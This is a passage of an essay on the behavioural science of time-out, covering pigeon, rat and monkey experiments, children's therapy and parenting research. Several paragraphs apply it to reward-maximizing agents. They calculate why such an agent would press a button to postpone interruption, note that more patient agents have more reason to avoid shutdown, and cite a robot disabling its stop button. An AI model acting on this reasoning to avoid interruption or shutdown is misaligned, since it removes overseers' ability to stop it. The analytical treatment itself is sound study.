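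This control removes one advantage of pecking, because time-in now follows whether or not the bird pecks, but the discounted gain remains. Suppose the time-out comes after 45 seconds if the bird pecks and after 10 seconds if it doesn't. The first 10 seconds of food are the same either way, but a peck moves the next 35 seconds of food from after the time-out to before it. At γ = 0.99 this is worth about 0.61 of a delivery, compared with 0.82 in the original procedure. The bird that stopped may have been pecking for the immediate change to time-in, or the smaller gain may not have been enough for it, and three birds are too few to tell which.

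Hackenberg and Defulio judged that positive reinforcement could still explain the pigeons' behavior after this series of experiments, because postponing time-out still brought the birds shorter delays to food. They considered such ambiguity inevitable. A time-out is aversive only relative to the time-in around it, and it would stop being aversive if the two didn't differ in the rate or delay of reward.

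### Why postponement experiments cannot separate the two views

A short calculation shows how far the problem extends. Suppose that each second of time-in brings an average of *r* units of reward, and that each second of time-out has a cost of *c* units because it is unpleasant. Let *I* be the discounted number of seconds that a bird spends in time-in from now on, and *O* the discounted number in time-out. Every second belongs to one or the other, so *I* + *O* always equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The bird's return is

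*rI* − *cO* = (*r* + *c*)*I* − *c*/(1 − γ).

The last term is the same whatever the bird does, so a bird that dislikes time-out intensely and one that does not mind it will rank their options in the same order, by how much discounted time-in each provides. This also holds in the second experiment, where postponement had a drawback. Disliking time-out widens the gap between the options but does not change which one is better.

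The calculation assumes that food arrives at a steady rate throughout time-in and that the unpleasantness of a time-out is proportional to its length. An experiment can tell the two views apart when one of these assumptions fails. Kaufman and Baron's rats hesitated before the press that brought a time-out. They received no milk while they hesitated, so an extra second of time-in was worth nothing to them. An animal that maximized discounted milk would have pressed immediately, because waiting only delayed the milk further. An animal that also counted a fixed penalty for the time-out would have pressed immediately if the later milk outweighed the penalty, and otherwise would have stopped for good. The rats did neither, which suggests that they were not maximizing either kind of return.

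Hackenberg and Defulio draw a stronger conclusion from the same experiment. They argue that time-out acts directly on the punished response, as shock does, and not through the value of the food. Their evidence is that hungrier rats hesitated less. But hungrier rats also had more reason to get to the next milk quickly, so an account based only on reward could also explain the finding.

The best evidence against a pure lost-reward view comes from experiments in which a response does not change the food. *Avian Emotions* describes one in which pigeons alternated between periods of frequent food and periods of less food or none. At any time a bird could peck a second key, which turned off all the lights in the box but did not affect the food. The birds pecked this key more during the poorer periods. Discounting cannot explain these pecks, since they did not bring food any sooner, and the birds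 may have been escaping from a signal of non-reward. However, they also had less to do at the food key during those periods, and so had more time to peck elsewhere. Although the experiment concerns an unpleasant signal rather than a time-out that follows an act, it suggests that missing reward can affect pigeons in ways that a sum of rewards leaves out.

Holtyn's rats, however, did not avoid time-outs from plain water, which they could drink freely in their home cages. If time-out were unpleasant regardless of what it interrupted, they should have learned to avoid these time-outs too. Holtyn also describes Fantino's 1977 delay-reduction hypothesis, under which both views are partly right. It holds that a signal becomes aversive when it accompanies a drop in the overall rate of reward, and rewarding when it accompanies a rise. Time-out could then be unpleasant to an animal, but only because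 of the reward it takes away.

### What difference it makes

Hackenberg and Defulio think researchers can ignore the distinction between positive and negative reinforcement for some theoretical purposes but should keep it in practice, because it helps them decide what to try next. Someone who assumes time-outs are aversive will test whether they punish an act or whether an animal will work to avoid them. Someone who thinks time-outs work through lost reward will vary the amount of reward available during time-in. So a teacher whose time-outs aren't working could lengthen them or make the ordinary lesson more rewarding.

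For an agent that maximizes return, the question has a definite answer, because its designer either includes the penalty *c* in the reward function or leaves it out. Even without *c*, the agent can have a reason to avoid interruption. In the example with γ = 0.99, it values immediate time-in at 1.82 and time-in after a 60-second interruption at 1.00, so it would press a button to postpone the interruption, as the pigeons did. Whether a particular agent learns to do this depends on how its algorithm updates its value estimates.

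An agent's reason for avoiding interruption determines what would stop the avoidance. An agent without a penalty would be indifferent to the 60-second interruption if it received an extra reward of 0.82 when the interruption began, while an agent with a penalty would need a larger reward. If no further reward is available, an agent without a penalty loses nothing by being interrupted, but an agent penalized for each second of interruption would still try to prevent it.

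A more patient agent, meaning one with a higher γ, has less reason to avoid a pause but more reason to avoid a shutdown. At γ = 0.999, the agent loses only about 0.13 of a delivery to the same 60-second interruption, because the delayed food keeps nearly all of its value. If the interruption permanently cancels the food, as a shutdown would, the agent loses the full discounted value of the 45 seconds, which rises from 1.82 at γ = 0.99 to 2.20 at γ = 0.999.

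## The case that the effect depends on what is interrupted

Both views so far assume that the subject prefers time-in, the ordinary situation, to the interruption. The pigeons and rats were hungry, and time-in provided food. But a time-out also suspends anything unpleasant about time-in, such as work, waiting or a teacher's demands. On a third view, therefore, the effect of an interruption depends on what it interrupts. It punishes the act that led to it when time-in is better than the pause, has no effect when the two are about equal, and rewards the act when time-in is worse.

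Few would dispute that interruption can act as a reward when the interrupted situation contains nothing good. In experiments published in 1987, rats that had to keep postponing electric shocks would also press another lever for a time-out from the shock schedule. They stopped pressing it when it produced only the time-out signals for two minutes while the shock schedule kept running, so they had been working for relief from the schedule rather than for the change in signals. Verhave had concluded in 1962 that such time-outs were a weak reward for rats, but most later experiments contradict this. More surprisingly, animals will also take time-outs from situations in which they are being fed.

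### Animals that imposed time-outs on themselves

Azrin reported in 1961 that pigeons working for food imposed time-outs on themselves, and did so more as each food delivery required more pecks. Hackenberg and Defulio count this among several experiments in which animals escaped from signals of a period with little reward.

Appel (1963), in *Aversive Aspects of a Schedule of Positive Reinforcement*, studied six pigeons that pecked one key for food on several fixed-ratio schedules and could also peck a second key. In one condition, a peck at the second key changed the lights and suspended the food schedule, as in an ordinary time-out. In another, the peck changed the lights but the birds could still earn food. In both conditions, another peck at the second key restored the original lights, so each bird controlled how long the change lasted. In a control condition, pecking the second key had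 no effect.

When pecks at the second key changed the lights, the number of these pecks depended on the ratio, which is the number of pecks required for food. The birds usually pecked the second key before starting a new run of pecks for food, when the next delivery was farthest away. If they could still earn food under the changed lights, the periods they spent there grew exponentially longer as the ratio increased.

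Rats did much the same in a 1964 experiment. Three presses on a separate lever gave them 30 seconds without access to food, and they used this lever more as the number of presses required for each reward became hard to sustain. They typically did so only in the pause after a reward. When the experimenter mixed two ratios without signalling which was in force, the rats took their time-outs partway between one reward and the next. By then a rat could presumably tell that it was on the longer ratio, because the shorter one would already have produced food.

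A larger ratio makes time-in worse because each delivery requires more work and takes longer to arrive. But weighing food against work does not by itself explain why an animal would take a break and then resume. If the next delivery is worth the pecks it requires, the bird should start at once, and if it isn't, a pause won't make it so unless the bird is tired and recovers. Appel's pigeons also changed the lights even when doing so did not affect the food schedule. They may have come to dislike the original lights, which signalled a long run of pecking.

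### Monkeys that made errors on purpose

Monkeys have used mistakes much as Appel's pigeons used a key reserved for changing the lights. Redd, Sidman and Fletcher (1974), in *Timeout as a Reinforcer for Errors in a Serial Position Task*, taught monkeys to press keys in a set order and followed errors with time-outs. The monkeys learned the order, but later they began pressing the same wrong key as soon as a trial started, trial after trial. They did this even when fully bright keys marked the correct choices, so they had not simply forgotten what to press.

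The experimenters then stopped giving a time-out for one of the first errors, and the monkeys switched to a different first error that still produced a time-out. When none of the first errors produced a time-out, the monkeys stopped responding. A tired or careless monkey would have had no reason to change keys like this, so the time-outs must have been rewarding the errors rather than punishing them.

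The repeated errors began earlier in the session when the monkeys had eaten beforehand or when the experimenters made rewards less frequent. Both changes made time-in less valuable without changing the time-out. A monkey may well have disliked a time-out at the start of a session, while it was hungry, and worked to get the same time-out an hour later.

A monkey that did not want to work could have sat still, as the monkeys eventually did. Pressing a wrong key took a little effort and brought no food, so the time-out seems to have offered more than a rest. Perhaps the monkeys, like Appel's pigeons, wanted to escape the task's lights.

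Rilling and colleagues similarly found in 1969 that pigeons would escape from a signal of no food, even though escaping brought them no food either. One possible reason is frustration, which *Avian Emotions* describes as a temporary state that follows when an animal expects a reward and does not get it. A lit key may keep a pigeon expecting food in a chamber where lit keys often produce it, and removing the signal may end that expectation.

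### Two children whose time-outs backfired

Therapists have produced the same reversal by accident. In *Some determinants of the reinforcing and punishing effects of timeout*, Solnick, Rincover and Peterson (1977) tried to reduce a six-year-old autistic girl's tantrums by following each one with a time-out, but the tantrums became substantially more frequent. They then added and removed parts of the procedure to find out why. The main reason was that time-out gave the girl an opportunity for self-stimulation, which is repetitive behavior that a person seems to find rewarding for the sensations it produces. According to Hackenberg and Defulio, time-out worked as a punisher only when the therapists restrained the girl to prevent this.

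That last result is harder to interpret because the restraint may itself have been unpleasant, so the girl could have been avoiding the restraint rather than the loss of time-in. The initial increase in tantrums does not have this problem. If she had been indifferent to the time-outs, her tantrums would have stayed about as frequent as before.

The other participant was a 16-year-old boy with an intellectual disability who spat and injured himself. Time-out had failed to reduce this behavior and had at first made it more frequent. Solnick and colleagues kept the time-out the same and changed the time-in, during which the boy worked on a task where correct answers gave him access to toys. In the "impoverished" version, he got one of the same six toys each time. In the "enriched" version, he had a variety of new toys and a lot of contact with the therapist. Time-out punished the behavior more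 effectively during the enriched version.

New toys and company might reduce spitting without any time-outs, by giving the boy something better to do. Crediting the time-outs requires comparing an enriched time-in that includes them with an equally enriched one that does not. The study's multiple-baseline design did give some protection against coincidence. In this design, experimenters introduce a change at different times for different behaviors or settings and check that each improves only after its own change begins.

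The therapists could thus make time-out less attractive than time-in either by taking something away from time-out, as they did with the girl, or by adding something to time-in, as they did with the boy. Advice to parents includes the first method. For example, *Time-Out with Young Children*, a review for practitioners, recommends a location that offers as few rewarding activities as possible.

### Time-out as a way out of work

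Unlike a playroom, a classroom has a teacher who keeps asking children to do things. Plummer, Baer and LeBlanc (1977), in *Functional considerations in the use of procedural timeout and in effective alternative*, studied two children in special preschool classes. One was disruptive and played inappropriately. Two teachers used rewards, regular instructions and a typical time-out procedure with this child, then dropped only the time-outs, and later brought them back. With the other child, who ate inappropriately, the teachers started with instructions and rewards, and one of them then tried various combinations with and without time-out.

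In both experiments, time-out seemed to increase the behavior it followed. Plummer and colleagues concluded that it acted as negative reinforcement, because misbehaving got the children away from the teacher's instructions. The classroom already offered a reward before the teachers introduced time-outs, so a teacher has to consider how much time-in demands of the child as well as whether it contains something the child likes.

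Plummer and colleagues instead recommended paced instructions, which the teacher gives at a set rate whatever the child does. Throwing food does not delay the next instruction, so it stops being a way to escape instructions. Together with rewards, paced instructions reduced inappropriate behavior to near zero.

Hackenberg and Defulio describe a 2001 experiment in which DeLeon and colleagues compared rewards and breaks in a ten-year-old autistic child. At first, the child could earn tangible rewards by complying with instructions or get a time-out from the instructions through problem behavior, and problem behavior predominated. The experimenters then let the child choose between tangible rewards and breaks, and varied how much the child had to do. When the requirement was small, the child consistently preferred the tangible rewards. As it grew, the child chose breaks more often, and the preferences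 became mixed.

DeLeon and colleagues suggested that the larger requirement made breaks more valuable by reducing the rate of reward during time-in. Suppose a toy is worth 10 units to the child and the effort of each task is worth −1. With a toy after every 5 tasks, each task brings an average of 2 units from toys, so the child gains 1 unit per task after effort. With a toy after every 10 tasks, the child gains nothing overall, and with a toy after every 20, the child loses half a unit per task. A break worth 0 therefore becomes the better choice when a toy requires more than 10 tasks, although the break itself has not changed. The child's preference shifted more gradually than this, as expected if the value of toys and the effort of tasks varied from moment to moment.

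If a pupil shouts to get out of a task, a time-out from the task rewards the shouting. Negative reinforcement, such as escape from a task, maintains about a third of cases of problem behavior among people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to *Accumulated and Distributed Response-Reinforcer Arrangements during the Treatment of Escape-Maintained Problem Behavior*. This figure does not describe children in general, however. The meta-analysis *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* found that time-out for disobedience reliably increased compliance in parenting experiments.

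### Blocking an act

The time-outs in these experiments began after the act was over. An overseer can also stop the act itself, for instance by catching a person's hand on its way to the mouth. Behavior analysts call this response blocking, and they use it mainly for self-injury that persists because of the sensations it produces, regardless of how other people respond. If the behavior declines, there are again two explanations. Blocking may punish the attempt by being unpleasant, or it may only withhold the sensation, which would be extinction.

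*A Methodology for Distinguishing Between Extinction and Punishment Effects* (Lerman and Iwata, 1996) describes a way to tell whether blocking a behavior works as extinction or as punishment, which is to block only some of the attempts. Suppose a caregiver blocks every second attempt. If blocking is extinction, the other attempts still bring their usual sensation, so the person is in effect rewarded for one attempt in two. Intermittent reward maintains behavior well, so the attempts should continue, and they may even become more frequent because it now takes two attempts to get what one used to bring. If blocking is punishment, half of the attempts lead to something unpleasant, and the person may give up even though the other half still succeed.

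The participant, whose self-injury was hand mouthing, responded as expected if blocking were punishment. But in *Distinguishing Between Extinction and Punishment Effects of Response Blocking*, Smith, Russo and Le (1999) repeated the procedure with a woman who poked her eyes, and the pattern suggested extinction. A public record of replications lists this as a failure to replicate, but it is a failure only if blocking should have the same effect on everyone. The method was meant to find out which effect blocking has in a particular case. Because each experiment had only one participant, we cannot tell whether the difference came from the person, the behavior or the way the caregivers blocked it.

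The method requires interrupting some acts and letting others succeed. It would not work for an interruption that ends the whole activity, since no further attempts would follow.

### Stopping an activity

An overseer often interrupts an activity without objecting to it. A parent who calls a child away from a game usually wants the child to come to dinner, not to play less. *Assessment and Treatment of Problem Behavior Occasioned by Interruption of Free-Operant Behavior* (Hagopian, Bruzek and colleagues, 2007) dealt with problem behavior that such interruptions set off. "Free-operant behavior" here roughly means what people do when they can do as they like.

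In the time-out experiments, misbehavior caused the interruption. Here the interruption comes first, and the subject may do something to end it. If a child screams when a parent puts a game away, and the parent gives it back, screaming has worked as an escape. To test whether this keeps the behavior going, behavior analysts use a functional analysis, in which they arrange different consequences for the behavior and compare how often it occurs under each. They can then treat it with differential reinforcement, which means rewarding another behavior instead, such as asking politely for the game.

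An enjoyable time-in makes time-out effective as a punisher, but it also gives the child a reason to resist the interruption. When a teacher takes a child out of a dull lesson, the child has no reason to scream to get back in.

Vasquez and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Advance Notice on Problem Behavior Occasioned by Interruptions*, found that a warning could be enough to prevent the resistance. A seven-year-old girl with autism hit, cried and ran off when adults stopped her play. When they began to warn her two minutes before each interruption, with a kitchen timer that beeped, the problem behavior disappeared, even though the interruption still ended her play. The adults did not have to wait out her outbursts until she learned that outbursts did not work. If frustration depends on expecting a reward that does not come, the warning may have worked by changing what she expected. She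 may also have used the two minutes to finish what she was doing.

### A rule for predicting the effect

Hackenberg and Defulio give a minimum condition for time-out to punish, which is that time-in must be more reinforcing than time-out. To express this, we can extend the earlier calculation for pigeons, with its reward of *r* per second of time-in and its cost of *c* per second of time-out. Suppose that time-in also imposes demands that cost *d* units per second, and that time-out offers rewards of its own, such as self-stimulation, worth *s* units per second. The difference in value between a second of time-in and a second of time-out is

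*D* = (*r* − *d*) − (*s* − *c*) = *r* + *c* − *d* − *s*.

Time-out punishes when *D* is positive, does nothing when *D* is zero and rewards when *D* is negative. For the girl with tantrums, *s* was large until the therapists prevented self-stimulation. For the boy who spat, the new toys and attention raised *r*. The preschool children had a large *d*. Interruption should also reward an artificial agent that loses points for every step it works, since stopping would save it points.

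This rule is compatible with both earlier views. Time-out may be somewhat unpleasant in itself, with *c* above zero, or it may matter only because it takes away reward, with *c* equal to zero. The experiments with monkeys and children rule out only a *c* so large that time-out is always worse than time-in.

To predict anything, one has to estimate *D* before seeing what the time-out does. If a lesson is judged unpleasant because the pupil misbehaved to get out of it, no result could count against the rule. One way to get an independent estimate is to offer the subject a free exit, like the second key in Appel's experiment, and measure how often the subject uses it. Hackenberg and Defulio suggest borrowing the tests that clinicians already use to find out which rewards a person prefers. Such a test might show that a time-out punishes a child during plentiful social attention and rewards the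 same child during instruction, so the clinician would know when to use it.

Some of the pigeon experiments contradict the rule even when the sign of *D* is almost certain. Darkness should have reduced pecking in Ferster's and Lattal's birds, but it did not, and Lattal's birds pecked more. Ferster's time-outs may have been too infrequent to matter, but that would not explain the increase in Lattal's birds.

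The rule also does not reliably predict the size of the effect. It wrongly predicts more suppression in Kaufman and Baron's hungrier rats. Hunger did have the expected effect in the monkeys, since those that had eaten beforehand began to seek time-outs sooner. The results may differ because the rats' punished press led to milk, while the monkeys' errors brought them no closer to food. Predicting how much a time-out will suppress an act therefore requires considering what the act earns, as well as the value of time-in.

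More frequent food does not always make time-out more aversive. Holtyn found that rats generally worked harder to avoid time-outs when food came more often, but Toegel and colleagues, also studying rats, found no clear relationship between how often food came and how aversive time-out was.

When two situations offer the same reward, the rule predicts that animals will not prefer one to the other. This fits the rats that stopped pressing when it produced only the signals of relief from shock. The prediction fails for Appel's pigeons, which changed the lights although they could earn food either way, and for the pigeons that escaped from a signal of no food. The rule could account for these results if the lights had a value of their own, but that value would need to be measured separately.

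The girl with the kitchen timer is a different kind of exception. She resisted only the interruptions that came without warning. Her play was presumably just as enjoyable when she had a warning, and the interruption took away as much of it, so *D* was about the same in both cases.

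## Whether time-out teaches avoidance of the person who imposes it

In most of the experiments so far, a timer or a circuit imposed the time-outs. Unlike a pigeon dealing with a circuit, a child can hide misbehavior from the parent who imposes a time-out, stay away from that parent or attack them. The finding that laboratory animals work to avoid time-outs therefore does not show what a child will learn to avoid.

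Suppose a father sends his daughter to a chair for three minutes whenever he sees her hit her brother. She may stop hitting him, or she may hit him only when her father is out of the room. She may start keeping away from her father. Or she may act against her father, such as by screaming until he gives up on time-outs. In the first three cases, he sees less hitting and may conclude that the time-outs have worked. But adults can't tell from a drop in the misbehavior they see whether a child has given it up or is hiding it. Evidence that the daughter hides her hitting also wouldn't show that she avoids or resents her father.

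### Sidman's argument against coercion

Murray Sidman, who did some of the early experiments on shock avoidance, became the best-known critic of punishment among behavior analysts. *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (Sidman, 1993) defined coercion as control by punishment or the threat of it, or by letting people escape or avoid punishment. His examples of coercion in families include isolating people and taking away their privileges, so a time-out that punishes would count as coercion.

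Sidman argued that punishment stops behavior without teaching a replacement or weakening the need behind it. A boy who comes out of reform school still wants what he used to steal. Punishment, he thought, can teach only escape and avoidance, often in forms that the punisher did not intend. The Code of Hammurabi, for example, set harsh punishments for physicians whose treatment failed. Sidman supposed that this made physicians more careful but left many very ill patients untreated, because no physician would take the risk.

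Sidman also held that whatever signals punishment becomes a punisher itself. The person who punishes is one such signal, so "anyone who uses shock becomes a shock". Students drop out of schools that humiliate them, and children leave coercive parents as soon as they can. People who cannot get away eventually fight back. The punisher gets immediate relief each time the behavior stops, and so punishes more.

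Behavior analysts call this fighting back "countercontrol." *Countercontrol*, by Spencer, King and colleagues, describes it as a response to attempted control that serves to avoid or escape the unpleasant conditions the controller creates. Skinner introduced the term some 70 years ago, but researchers have not used it widely. In the warehouse example, the robot that disables its stop button comes closest to countercontrol.

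Sidman relied on laboratory research, much of it with shock, and acknowledged that applying it to everyday life meant taking many liberties. His everyday examples, such as divorce and school vandalism, have many possible causes. The argument is also hard to apply to time-out in particular, because time-out punishes only if time-in is better, and at home the parent provides much of what makes time-in good. The father in the example signals games and company as well as time-outs. If he gives time-outs often and rarely plays with his daughter, he may well become someone to avoid, but his use of time-out does not by itself imply that he will.

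### How well the side effects are supported

In *Punishment and its putative fallout*, Fontes and Shahan (2021) checked five claims from Sidman's 1989 book on coercion against the available data: that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily, that signals of punishment become punishers, that punishment increases escape and avoidance, that it causes aggression, and that it leads to countercontrol. They considered the concerns reasonable but found no strong empirical evidence that these problems are necessarily universal, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

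This conclusion allows for side effects that are common but not universal, or serious but brief. Time-out may also have side effects that aren't specific to punishment. The girl with the kitchen timer used to hit adults and run off when they stopped her play, even though nobody was punishing her. If ending something enjoyable is enough to cause aggression, time-out may cause it, but so will ordinary interruptions such as calling a child to dinner.

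*A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* cites Fontes and Shahan's review for the view that side effects may be less widespread than previously believed. That goes a little further than the review. Fontes and Shahan found that strong evidence was lacking, and called for more research on side effects and better theories of when to expect them.

### When the punisher is away

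Experimenters can test whether an animal holds back only when a punisher is present by alternating two signals. The animal's responses earn food under both signals, but are also punished under one of them. If the animal slows down as soon as that signal appears, it is responding to the signal, as a girl would be responding to her father if she stopped hitting whenever he walked in. If it slows down only after the first punishment, it is responding to the punishment.

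In a 1956 experiment, Azrin's pigeons could peck for food throughout, but while an orange light was on, some pecks also brought shocks at unpredictable times. The birds almost immediately stopped pecking in the orange light. At other times they pecked as much as before or slightly more. After Azrin stopped the shocks, the birds did not peck in the orange light for several sessions, and then their pecking recovered.

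In a 1975 experiment, Weisman used a white line on a green key to signal that every peck would bring a shock. He then tested the birds with the line alone and no shocks. They pecked slowly at first but soon pecked at a high rate. When he shocked their pecks on the plain green key, they slowed down only after a shock. They had apparently learned to stop when shocked and paid little attention to the line.

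*Stimulus Control of Punishment Effects* (Doughty, Doughty and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 67 experiments to see which of these patterns was more common. Five clearly showed subjects responding to the signal, seven clearly showed them responding to the punishment, and the other 55 were ambiguous. In some of the ambiguous experiments, every response was punished and only average response rates were reported, so an animal that responded once, was punished and stopped would look much like one that never responded.

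Shock was the punisher in 44 of the 67 experiments, including all five that gave a clear case (four with pigeons and one with rats). At most 23 experiments can have used time-out, and none of those gave a clear case, nor did any of the 23 experiments with people. In their own laboratory work with people, some of the reviewers found that the signal came to control behavior only when they delayed the punisher and gave instructions.

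Doughty and colleagues concluded that it was premature to say, as Sidman did, that a signal of punishment automatically becomes a punisher. But they may have been too strict for this purpose, since they excluded about 20 experiments only because they lacked a control for fear, in which shocks come regardless of what the animal does. Without that control, we can't tell whether an animal stopped responding because the signal frightened it or because it had learned that its responses bring shock. That distinction hardly matters for Sidman's claim, because a person who frightens a child is already unpleasant to be near.

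Azrin's experiment shows that an animal can learn exactly when it is safe to respond. The birds had no reason to stop pecking when the light was off, because pecking still brought food and no shock. When a parent punishes only what he sees, his presence similarly signals that punishment is possible, as the orange light did for the birds. We cannot tell from these experiments whether a few minutes on a chair would teach a child the difference as sharply as shock taught the pigeons.

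### Lying in a punitive school

Talwar and Lee (2011) provide the most direct evidence that punishment can teach children to conceal what they have done. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), they studied three- and four-year-old West African children from the same neighborhood, some from a harshly punitive school and others from a non-punitive one. The children from the punitive school were more inclined to lie to conceal misbehavior, and their lies were more convincing.

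Carol Church, writing about the study for a University of Florida family blog, reports that the researchers suggested the children lied, and lied well, because they had learned to fear physical punishment. The study is therefore evidence about hitting children and does not show that time-out teaches lying.

Even for physical punishment, the comparison has limits. Talwar and Lee called it a natural experiment, meaning they compared existing schools and did not assign children to them at random. Families who chose the punitive school may have differed in other ways, including in how they punished children at home. But the families lived in the same neighborhood, which removes some of these differences, and a randomized version would probably be unethical.

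A child who lies can keep misbehaving and avoid a beating, but still has to be around the teacher. The study does not show whether the children also kept away from their teachers or resisted them.

### Leaving the chair and fighting back

Children often try to leave the time-out chair, so adults need a way to enforce the time-out. Roberts (1988), in *Enforcing chair timeouts with room timeouts*, randomly assigned preschoolers who did this to one of two methods. When a child got off the chair, an adult either gave a quick spank or took the child to a small room for a brief second time-out. The two methods stopped escapes equally well.

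Leaving the chair passes the escape test, but it is little evidence that the child is avoiding the adult. A child may get down to return to the toys or to go to the parent who imposed the time-out. The practical lesson of the experiment is that parents do not need to hit children to keep them on the chair. When other studies use spanking to enforce time-out, any fear or avoidance they find may come from the spanking rather than the time-out.

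*Time-Out with Young Children* reports a comparison, among preschoolers with disruptive behavior, of time-outs ended by the parents and time-outs ended by the children. When the parents decided when to end a time-out, the children followed 78 percent of their parents' instructions and needed an average of 6.5 time-outs. When the children decided, they followed 44 percent and needed an average of 16. This may be because a child who can leave at will loses very little by going to time-out, or because getting out teaches the child that resistance works.

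Parents can also reward resistance by ending a time-out in the middle of a tantrum. Children were less disruptive in later time-outs when parents waited for quiet before ending each one than when parents ended it after a fixed time. So at least some of the disruption seems to depend on what it achieves, as we would expect if it were countercontrol.

Aggression during a time-out is easy to miss because researchers typically exclude that period from their analysis. *Aggression and Crying as Side Effects of Time-Out* (Slocum, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) measured both behaviors during time-in and time-out in 11 participants who were aggressive, destroyed property or did dangerous things on the playground. The amounts varied among participants, with no common pattern. This fits Fontes and Shahan's conclusion that side effects need not be universal, but a therapist still cannot assume they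 will be absent in a particular child.

Crying and kicking are hard to interpret. Critics of time-out see distress, while *Time-Out with Young Children* suggests that the child may be protesting against a new limit. A child could be both distressed and protesting. Researchers have published surprisingly little on how children experience such a common procedure.

### Time-out at home and in the clinic

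In a fair amount of research, however, time-out improved behavior without obvious harm. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, by Leijten and colleagues, pooled 19 randomized experiments on individual parenting techniques. Time-out increased compliance by 0.84 to 1.72 standard deviations, depending on whether parents or observers measured it. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Briefly ignoring the child after disobedience also increased compliance. Praise did not reliably do so, though the estimates were so uncertain that it may still have a useful effect.

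That result is awkward for Sidman, who recommended positive reinforcement as the alternative to punishment. But the seven experiments that tested time-out all took place in laboratories, and most lasted a single session. One session may be too short for praise to work, and it gives a child little time to learn to avoid a parent. Compliance here means doing what a parent asks, which normally requires the parent to be there, so a child who obeyed in the laboratory and misbehaved alone would have counted as a complete success.

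The longer studies have weaker designs. *Using Time-out for Child Conduct Problems in the Context of Trauma* (Roach, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether time-out harms children who have already experienced abuse, neglect or other adversity. Critics fear that such children experience it as abandonment. The study included 205 Sydney families with children aged two to nine who had serious conduct problems. Parents in 156 families attended about ten weekly sessions on encouraging good behavior and setting limits, including how to use time-out. The other 49 families were on a waiting list.

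Afterward, parents filled in a questionnaire about their children's emotional and behavioral problems, and the children in the program scored 4.55 points lower than those on the waiting list. The 34 children in the program with the most adversity started 3.46 points above the others in it, but by the end the gap was 1.49 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Roach and colleagues also tested whether the children were behaving better out of fear. They expected fear to increase anxiety and depression, especially in children with a history of adversity. Instead, children who had suffered more maltreatment began with worse anxiety and depression than the other children and finished at about the same level as them. This is better evidence against fear than improved behavior alone, because a frightened child might also behave well.

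Still, every family received the whole program, so more praise and attention from parents could have helped the children enough to hide some harm from time-out. Roach and colleagues thought this unlikely, because other research has found that time-out is one of the components that make such programs effective. They also did not assign families at random. Children who start with unusually high scores tend to improve somewhat without treatment, which may account for part of the narrowing gap between the groups. Isolating the effect of time-out would require comparing the program with an otherwise identical one without time-out.

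Knight and colleagues looked for harm years later by comparing children whose parents reported using time-out when the child was three (28 percent) with children whose parents did not. Wolters Kluwer (2019) reports that they found no later differences in anxiety, depression, aggression, rule-breaking or self-control, after accounting for what made parents more likely to use time-out. Physical punishment was associated with more behavior problems. This difference is a reason not to apply findings about hitting to time-out, although difficult children may also provoke more hitting.

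Xu, Tully and Dadds (2024), in *Generation time-out grows up*, asked two samples of young adults, 407 psychology students in Sydney and 535 Australians without a university education, what they remembered about time-out. Of the students, 82 percent had experienced it, as had 87 percent of the others. Among the students who had, only 23 percent remembered their parents being calm about it and 31 percent remembered it coming right after the misbehavior. About 58 percent said they faced a further consequence if they escaped.

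People whose parents had followed professional advice on time-out more closely reported slightly better mental health in both samples. In the student sample, they were also less likely to keep an emotional distance from other people, but this result did not replicate in the second sample. How often the students had been in time-out was unrelated to the quality of their current relationship with their parents. This last finding comes closest to testing whether time-out drives children away from the people who impose it, and it shows no such effect.

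But these are memories of events between the ages of two and eight, and how well an adult is doing now may affect whether they remember a calm parent or an angry one. Parents who used time-out well may also have been better parents in other ways, although Xu and colleagues adjusted for several measures of parenting. The analysis of mental health left out people who had never had a time-out, so it compares time-out done well with time-out done badly and cannot show that children are better off with time-out than without it.

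In their summary of earlier research, Xu and colleagues mention only one study that linked time-out to harm. It found a weak correlation (0.13) with children's anxiety, but it did not define time-out. Parents carry out time-outs in very different ways, so some of the time-outs in the study may have consisted of shouting at a child and shutting the door.

None of this research shows that time-out teaches children to avoid their parents, but hardly any of it measured avoidance directly. Researchers could do so fairly easily, for example by recording whether a child approaches the parent less after a week of time-outs, or misbehaves more when the parent leaves the room.

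### Warnings and reasons

A parent can also warn a child before imposing time-out, so that the child can easily avoid it by obeying rather than by hiding or running away. *Time-Out with Young Children* cites an experiment in which children who got one warning received 2 time-outs on average, compared with 7 for children who got no warning.

One drawback is that a child may learn to wait for the warning before obeying. Counting time-outs would not reveal this, because a child who ignores every first request and obeys every warning never goes to time-out. A parent who mainly wants fewer confrontations may find this drawback acceptable.

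A warning also tells the child which act will lead to the time-out. Experiments with adults suggest that people often fail to work this out for themselves. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues had 135 people play a computer game in which they clicked on two planets to earn points. Each click had a 50 percent chance of earning 100 points. After a while, clicks on one planet also had a 20 percent chance of attracting a pirate ship, which stole a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. Clicks on the other planet attracted only a harmless ship.

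A click on the dangerous planet therefore earned the player 50 points on average but also lost them about 4 percent of their total on average (0.2 × 0.2). If we ignore a shield that players could sometimes buy, anyone with more than 1,250 points could expect to lose more than they gained by clicking there. Yet only 43 of the players learned to prefer the safe planet. The other 92 kept clicking on both and, on average, made no significant gain in points once the attacks had begun.

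These 92 players disliked the attacks as much as the others did. They knew which ship attacked them and clicked less while it was on the screen, but they had not learned that their own clicks brought it. They bought shields about as often as the other players but did not reliably save them for the pirate ship.

The punishment here was response cost, not time-out, and the players had no other person to avoid. But the result shows that punishment can make a signal unpleasant without reducing the act that causes it. Similarly, a child might learn that time-outs come when her father looks angry, without learning that they come when she hits her brother. She would have a reason to stay away from her father but no particular reason to stop hitting, and longer time-outs would probably not help.

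In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining the cause helps, with 267 people from 24 countries. After three rounds with pirates, they told the players which planet was attracting the pirates, and players had to answer questions about this correctly before continuing. Some players had already learned to avoid that planet. Others had been blaming the wrong thing and changed their choices once they knew. A third group kept clicking on the dangerous planet even after answering correctly. When 128 of the players returned six months later, their earlier pattern predicted how they learned and chose.

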